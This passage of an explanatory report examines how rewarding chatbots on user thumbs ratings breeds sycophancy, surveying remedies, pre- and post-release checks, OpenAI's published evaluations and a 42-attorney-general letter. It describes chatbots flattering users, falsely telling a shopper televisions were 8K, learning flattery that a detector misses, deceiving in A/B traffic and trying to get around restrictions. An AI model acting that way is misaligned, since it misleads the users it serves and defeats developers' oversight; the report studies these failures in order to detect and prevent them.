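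The penalty therefore worked on feedback about poems, under fairly mild optimisation. By the earlier formula for picking the best of k responses, choosing from 32 can move the policy by a KL divergence of at most 2.5. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers didn't use, could move it further. Some rewards may also not need the penalty. When Papadatos and Freedman repeated the test with a reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences, the ordinary reward already reduced sycophancy, though the penalty reduced it faster.

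Reinforcement learning would reward the model for flattery that the detector misses. Suppose the detector overlooks one flattering answer in ten, perhaps because the answer never says the plan is good and just starts helping with the launch party. With a penalty of 1.5, 9% of answers are flattering, but the detector flags only 2.8%. If the developer raises β from 2 to 4, the detected rate falls to 0.3% while the true rate rises to 16%, so a developer relying on the detector would think the extra training had helped.

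Shapira and colleagues warn of this risk, noting that people and models often convey a position through hints or selective framing. A detector must also identify which beliefs are false, which is feasible for quiz questions but much harder for a quarrel between friends. Penalizing all agreement would punish the model in the many cases where the user is right. At a minimum, the developer should measure sycophancy with a different method than the penalty uses.

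### Waiting for the outcome

A thumbs-up records how good a response seems before the user has acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this gives a chatbot an incentive to make users too optimistic. They propose showing the person giving feedback what happened next, or a plausible simulation of it, before they rate the conversation.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated shoppers choose between three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the shopper and decided what to buy. It also compared pairs of conversations, either immediately or after learning whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. The researchers scored the true benefit as −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable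 option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

Training the chatbot on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but pushed the true benefit below zero. In one case, the chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the models were 8K, when none were. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both satisfaction and benefit, and in the same case the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions were 8K.

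Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 paid participants, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable. Those who had bought something could also return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
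| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for a developer who relies on thumbs. People rated the two chatbots almost equally when the conversation ended, although one was misleading them into bad purchases. Participants' immediate ratings of that chatbot did not correlate significantly with what they gained, while their ratings of the other chatbot did. Training on immediate ratings seems to have removed much of the information those ratings carried about how much users benefited.

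The simulated outcomes can be imperfect, as long as they don't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the simulator never sees those claims, exaggerating a television's resolution can't improve the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing by it. In the running example, if every user reversed their rating after the plan failed, the user term would support the primary reward and flattery would fall to 0.2%. If only half did, the term would favour neither answer and flattery would return to 3.3%.

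Shopping is an unusually easy case because a table lists whether each product meets the user's stated need. A simulator has no such table for whether someone should leave a partner, and it may repeat the chatbot's errors. Waiting for real outcomes avoids that problem, but it can take months, and fewer people will answer questions about a conversation that old. Han and colleagues add that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, can be much harder to model, partly because they don't depend on any single response. Hindsight also depends on users discovering the harm, and someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a year later would rate the conversation the same way.

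### Reading users' replies

People often show that an answer has failed without clicking anything, by pointing out the error or asking again. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such replies in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model judged 17% of a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages to be negative about the previous answer, 1% positive and the rest neutral. Negative replies are therefore far more common than thumbs of either kind, and people often say in them what was wrong.

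The researchers had the language model sort replies into five levels of satisfaction and dropped most of the neutral ones, which left 186,000 examples. Reward models trained on these did about as well as conventional ones on standard tests, and particularly well on tests of factual accuracy. When a Llama model was trained with the larger of the two reward models, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%. None of these benchmarks is designed to measure sycophancy.

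Users complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had the language model check negative replies to refusals and correct the label when the refusal was justified. It corrected only 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. But without these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal to a harmful answer only 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. It also preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal 97.0% of the time, compared with 72.0%, so it had mostly learned to prefer any answer to a refusal.

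Han and colleagues had little success filtering the same bias out of their heart data. One difference is that Peng and colleagues changed the labels, which gave their reward model examples of refusals labeled as good, but the two teams also used different signals and models. The result also shows that a small number of labels can undermine a safety aim.

Users' replies are a biased signal too. Peng and colleagues count a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, which could reward a chatbot for leaving things out so that users have to ask. Flattered users are also unlikely to complain, so replies may do little about mistakes that users enjoy, though they make ordinary mistakes easier to detect than thumbs ratings do.

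### Using ratings to select or to diagnose

A developer can also take ratings out of the reward and use them only to choose training examples, as Nie and colleagues did with Meta's character chatbots. This limits how much a single round of training can change the model.

How the developer combines the scores still matters a great deal. Suppose the base policy in the running example writes four answers to a prompt. If the developer ranks them by user score alone, a flattering answer wins whenever at least one of the four is flattering. This happens 59% of the time, which is worse than the 40% under the original reward. If the developer ranks them by the primary reward and uses the user score only to break ties, a flattering answer wins only when all four flatter, about once in 600 prompts. Nie and colleagues describe the user signals as additional scores alongside their main reward model,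 so Meta's method lies between these extremes.

Using ratings only for diagnosis gives users' approval less direct influence on the model. The developer uses the ratings to choose which conversations annotators should examine, and trains only on the annotators' judgements. This could save a lot of effort, since in the BlenderBot data a reviewer who started with messages rated thumbs-down would find nearly three times as many faults per message as one who read unrated messages.

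Meta's character team used live conversations in a similar way. It noticed that the chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and traced this partly to its reward model, which favoured English. The team collected new comparisons to correct that bias, along with examples for fine-tuning. On a difficult test set, the share of answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Here, evidence from users improved the primary reward instead of competing with it. Nie and colleagues don't say whether the ratings or the conversations themselves revealed the problem.

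A developer who reviews only thumbs-down messages will miss failures that users like. The review also needs a random sample of conversations, and probably some thumbs-up conversations on subjects such as health and relationships. Annotators have blind spots too, but at least they don't rate a response higher because the user liked it.

### Limiting how far training goes

The last option is to leave the rewards unchanged and stop training before the model can fully exploit them. This addresses the over-optimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

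Nie and colleagues adopted a practical form of this after version 12 failed. They now want the reward model to prefer a new version's responses to the previous version's no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65% win rate means a typical gain of about 0.6 points per release, compared with 0.9 for version 12.

There is little support for the exact limit of 65%. Three of the eight public versions exceeded it on user traffic, and two of them, versions 11 and 14, were among the most successful. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 all respected the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%, and elsewhere they give the limit as 70%. They also judged success by engagement, so even a well-chosen limit would show when training stops pleasing users, not when it starts to harm them.

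A limit on each release restricts the speed of change more than the total amount. If eight successive versions each had a 60% win rate and the gains added up, the reward model would score the last version above the original 96% of the time.

Stopping early also can't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. In the running example, halving β to 1 reduces flattery from 40% to 29%, but lowering β further can't bring it below the base rate of 20%. If the user weight is only 0.5, training reduces flattery, so halving β does harm by leaving flattery at 13% instead of 8.4%.

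The gap between a model's win rates on user traffic and on internal conversations may be a better signal for when to stop. This gap set version 12 apart, and Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap as a warning. A developer could apply the same test to a user-feedback term by checking whether gains in predicted approval also appear on conversations from a different source.

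## What checks before and after release would reveal the problem?

Gains in predicted approval can persist on a second set of conversations even if they come from flattery. To detect flattery, a developer has to measure something that training on ratings did not push the model to improve. An A/B test scored by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't do this, as the formula for the ideal policy shows.

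Suppose a developer trains several candidate models that differ only in the weight on the user-feedback term. As that weight grows, the average user score changes at the rate

d(average r_user) / d(w_user) = β · Var(r_user)

where the variance is over the policy's own responses to a prompt. A variance is never negative, so putting more weight on ratings never lowers the average rating. If the term predicts real thumbs accurately, the test will favour whichever candidate the developer trained hardest on thumbs. In the running example, the version with a user weight of 1.5 flatters 40% of the time and the version without the term 3.3%, so the worse adviser wins easily.

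Such a test can still catch a model that has learned to exploit errors in the classifier, because predicted thumbs-up ratings will rise while real ones don't. The test can't show that users are approving of the wrong thing.

The same calculation for the primary reward gives

d(average r_primary) / d(w_user) = β · Cov(r_primary, r_user)

which is negative wherever the two rewards tend to disagree. A developer who measures the primary reward by itself can therefore see damage that the total hides.

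### Checks on the training run

Tracking each reward separately takes little effort. In the running example with a user weight of 1.5, the average total reward rises from 1.10 to 1.20 during training, which looks like success, but the primary reward falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Meta's team could see a similar loss in its heart experiment because it scored helpfulness separately on a fixed set of prompts.

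Tracking each reward separately can miss dilution, though. If a neutral user-rating term takes half the total weight, the primary reward still rises from 0.80 to 0.92 during training, but it would have reached 0.97 without the term. The developer can detect the shortfall only by training a second model without the ratings.

Before a release, the developer only needs to know whether adding ratings to this particular recipe made the model worse. This kind of ablation needs two models, one trained with the ratings and one without, though it helps to train each more than once because results vary between runs. Measuring how much each of three changes contributed to the problems in the April update would take eight models.

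Both checks work only if the primary reward can detect flattery. If the reward model misses the same flattery that users miss, its score will stay high while the trained model gets worse, so the developer also needs to test for flattery directly.

### Testing for sycophancy directly

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted by Georgetown Law, requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The quiz-question test from Williams and colleagues' simulations checks this directly. The user should suggest the correct answer in some of the questions, because otherwise a model could pass by always contradicting the user.

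OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two measurements of sycophancy. For the first, OpenAI scored each model's replies to a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could draw out a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. For the second, OpenAI checked a random sample of the fast model's replies in early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

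The live figures are valuable because they measure how the model behaved in an A/B test, whether or not users liked it. They also roughly match the 64% fall in the offline score. But OpenAI gives no starting rate, so the figures don't show how often GPT-5 still flattered people.

The test results may also not be independent of the training. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether the same grader produced the later test results. If the same grader was used, some of the improvement would be expected, and the test would miss any flattery that the grader failed to detect in training.

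OpenAI took more care to keep its tests independent of training when it checked for a different fault. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. OpenAI built them only after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have practised on them. In one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A sycophancy test written after training, with a different grader, would offer the same independence.

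Developers can also test a new model on real conversations before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took conversations from recent traffic, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI used these labels to estimate rates of prohibited content and deception. For instance, it expected about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns to potentially violate its harassment policy.

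The same method could compare flattery in two models on identical conversations, which an ordinary A/B test can't do. But it covers only one reply and can't show how the user would have responded. When OpenAI had a model replay its own past conversations, the estimated rates sometimes differed noticeably from the real ones.

### Breaking results down by group

An average over all users can improve while a small group is badly harmed. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, in the sense used by Williams and colleagues. An update raises the share of harmful replies they receive from 5% to 50% and lowers everyone else's from 3% to 2%. The overall rate falls from 3.04% to 2.96%, so a developer who looks only at that rate would record a slight gain in safety.

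OpenAI now reports one such breakdown, for users under 18. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduced tests for teenagers, drawn from difficult real conversations about topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. The tests for GPT-6 Astra also cover emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to the chatbot). Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories.

Age is a fairly easy attribute to test. Loneliness or the early stages of a delusion are not registered as user categories, and a chatbot may detect them from remembered conversations before the developer does. Test prompts therefore need to include cues that a user is vulnerable in these ways. The standard benchmarks that missed targeted harm in the simulations did not include such cues.

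### Letting expert testers stop a release

In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something was wrong with a model, and the company released it anyway. One objection to giving such testers a veto is that their judgement is slow and subjective. They disagree with one another and have their own tastes, and the users who found GPT-5 cold may like a warmer style than specialists do. A veto based on a feeling could block good updates.

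Developers can count expert testers' judgements, just as they count thumbs-up ratings, which are also subjective but can be collected in bulk. Testers could compare 50 pairs of replies from the old and new models, without knowing which is which, and pick the more sycophantic reply in each pair. If the models are equally sycophantic, there is only about a 3% chance that testers will pick the new model's reply at least 32 times. If the new model is more sycophantic, and testers have a 70% chance of picking its reply in each comparison, the chance of reaching 32 is about 86%. A small team could do this in a day or so, using the Model Spec as its written standard.

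Reaching 32 could trigger a larger evaluation instead of ending the launch. The quick, noisy test would then be used only to choose what to examine more closely. Slower checks can run while a small share of users has the new model. OpenAI completed the April rollout in two days, needed two more to conclude that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and then took about 24 hours to restore the old one. A staged release would have exposed fewer people during that time.

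Longer testing also delays updates that make answers more accurate. But an extra week for each of GPT-4o's five major updates would have added only five weeks of testing over about a year, which seems reasonable for a product that hundreds of millions of people consult about personal problems.

### Looking for harm after release

Rare harms are hard to find in a small A/B test. In Anthropic's study, severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, a test with 10,000 conversations per model would contain about eight such cases for each model. A developer would need roughly 31,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, and roughly 570,000 for the same chance of detecting a 20% increase. These sample sizes assume that the grader makes no mistakes.

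OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns that the company's live estimates for sensitive conversations have wide error bars, because bad responses are very rare and the A/B tests are fairly small. OpenAI therefore continues measuring after launch.

Live and offline tests can also give opposite results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on difficult offline conversations but better with real users, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. The offline conversations are usually very long and contain bad behaviour from earlier models, so a model can get worse in these extreme cases while improving for most people.

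Neither kind of test shows whether advice turned out well. To find out, a developer could randomly sample conversations, including unrated ones, and ask the users about them several weeks later. Sampling only current users would leave out those who stopped using the chatbot after following bad advice. Even a good sample would miss harm that users never discover, so developers would still need to test the model's behaviour directly.

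Return visits are a poor substitute for this kind of follow-up. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to a tool that flatters them or that they have come to depend on. This measure would have favoured HH, the sycophantic April version.

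### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

After the rollback, OpenAI promised several changes to its launch process, and its later documents show how far some of them went.

| Promise in spring 2025 | Later public evidence |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process | Offline and live scores for GPT-5 |
| Treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch | New behaviour tests, but some releases despite worse scores |
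| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Behaviour measured in live traffic, replayed conversations, simulated users |
| Offer an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 |
| Announce even subtle updates, with known limitations | August 2026 notice, with limitations in a separate system card |
| Give long-term satisfaction much more weight | A statement that OpenAI "changed how we use feedback" |

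The GPT-5 scores are the clearest sign that OpenAI kept its first promise. But it published no sycophancy score in the GPT-5.1 addendum, the GPT-5.2 safety evaluations in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), or the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models. The model-safety and health tests for GPT-6 Astra don't include one either. OpenAI may still run the evaluation privately, but outsiders can't tell from the published results whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

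OpenAI has published more about related problems. In October 2025 it reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. It then added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard checks before release. More recent versions of these checks use a simulated user who reacts to each reply, so a conversation can deteriorate over many turns as a real one might. In these tests, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 for emotional reliance and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.992, where 1 means every reply met OpenAI's policy.

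These scores can't replace a sycophancy test. A chatbot that calls a weak business plan brilliant could still pass if it never encourages the user to become attached to the chatbot.

Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI also used monitors that read the model's reasoning to measure deception in A/B test traffic. The reasoning version was deceptive 1.6% of the time, for example by inventing facts or misreporting a tool's output. OpenAI could score future A/B tests for sycophancy in the same way.

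The promise to block launches is harder to assess. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model it replaced. It still did better than the version from two months before that, so the choice of baseline affects how serious the decline looks. If OpenAI compared each model only with the last, a series of small declines could pass unnoticed, which a fixed limit would prevent. For example, if sycophancy rose by a fifth with every release, it would be about two and a half times as common after five.

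The August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the offline self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during live testing. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. In April 2025, OpenAI had also trusted a reassuring A/B test over a worrying internal signal. This time OpenAI checked for harmful replies in the live test, which is much better evidence than approval ratings. But when a harm is rare, finding no increase in a small test is weak evidence that there was none, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-5.1 implies.

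OpenAI announced that update in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which told users that the new model would offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful". The announcement described the benefits at length and linked to the system card, but did not itself mention the worse self-harm score. In 2025 OpenAI had promised to explain known limitations so that users could understand "the good and the bad", but someone who reads only this announcement still learns mostly about the benefits.

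The biggest gap is that OpenAI's August 2025 statement doesn't disclose whether thumbs ratings are still part of a reward, how much weight they have, or what replaced them. The GPT-5 card shows that user preferences still had some influence. OpenAI trains the router, which decides which model answers each message, partly on how often users prefer particular responses and when they switch models. A router can only choose between existing models, so it is less able to create new flattery than a reward in reinforcement learning, but it could still learn to send people to whichever model flatters them more.

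OpenAI also uses feedback in a safer way, to test models rather than as a reward. It keeps conversations in which users reported a factual error, then checks whether a new model repeats that error or makes any others there. This works for mistakes that annoy people, but few people will report a reply for praising them too much.

Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification. The GPT-5 scores, released a week later, partly addressed this criticism, but they came from OpenAI's own tests. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

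Anthropic has also reported progress. According to a secondary summary, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018 — Assessment* (2026), its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on an evaluation called Petri. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because the companies used different tests and starting points. A lower score is also not evidence of what a developer rewards. Practices can differ even within a company, as they did between Meta's two chatbot teams.

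### What state officials have asked for

On 9 December 2025, a coalition of 42 US attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Chai AI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The coalition asked the companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

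The attorneys general wrote that giving human feedback too much influence, for example by rewarding short-term thumbs ratings, can make a model more sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend. They cited OpenAI's account of the April update as evidence.

None of their 16 requests, however, would stop a company from training on user ratings or limit the weight it gives them. They ask companies to teach human annotators about sycophancy, which could improve the annotators' judgements, but a company can't teach the millions of users who rate responses. In the request closest to reward design, they ask a company that has already detected sycophantic outputs to publish the specific changes it makes to its training data, fine-tuning and evaluations.

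The requests would do more to change how companies release models. They include:

- testing for harmful sycophancy before release and publishing the results before the rollout
- letting outside researchers evaluate systems before release and publish without the company's approval
- naming executives who are responsible for sycophancy and tying staff performance measures to safety as well as growth
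- separating decisions about model safety from revenue optimisation
- recalling a product if the company can't stop the harmful outputs, and notifying users who were exposed to them

If OpenAI had followed these practices in April 2025, it would have had a sycophancy score for HH that outsiders could see, and a named executive would have had to defend the release. The company would also have directly contacted users who had received dangerous encouragement. Georgetown Law had already questioned OpenAI about this.

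The letter urges these changes but does not order them. Its legal warning is based on existing duties, such as warning users of risks, not selling defective products and avoiding unfair or deceptive practices. Those duties concern a product's effects, so a company could keep a thumbs reward if its chatbot did no unlawful harm. Engineers are therefore free to find their own solution, but officials have to detect the harm from outside, usually without the reward weights, ablations or live measurements that would explain it. The subpoena that 42 attorneys general served on OpenAI in June 2026 could give them some of that evidence.
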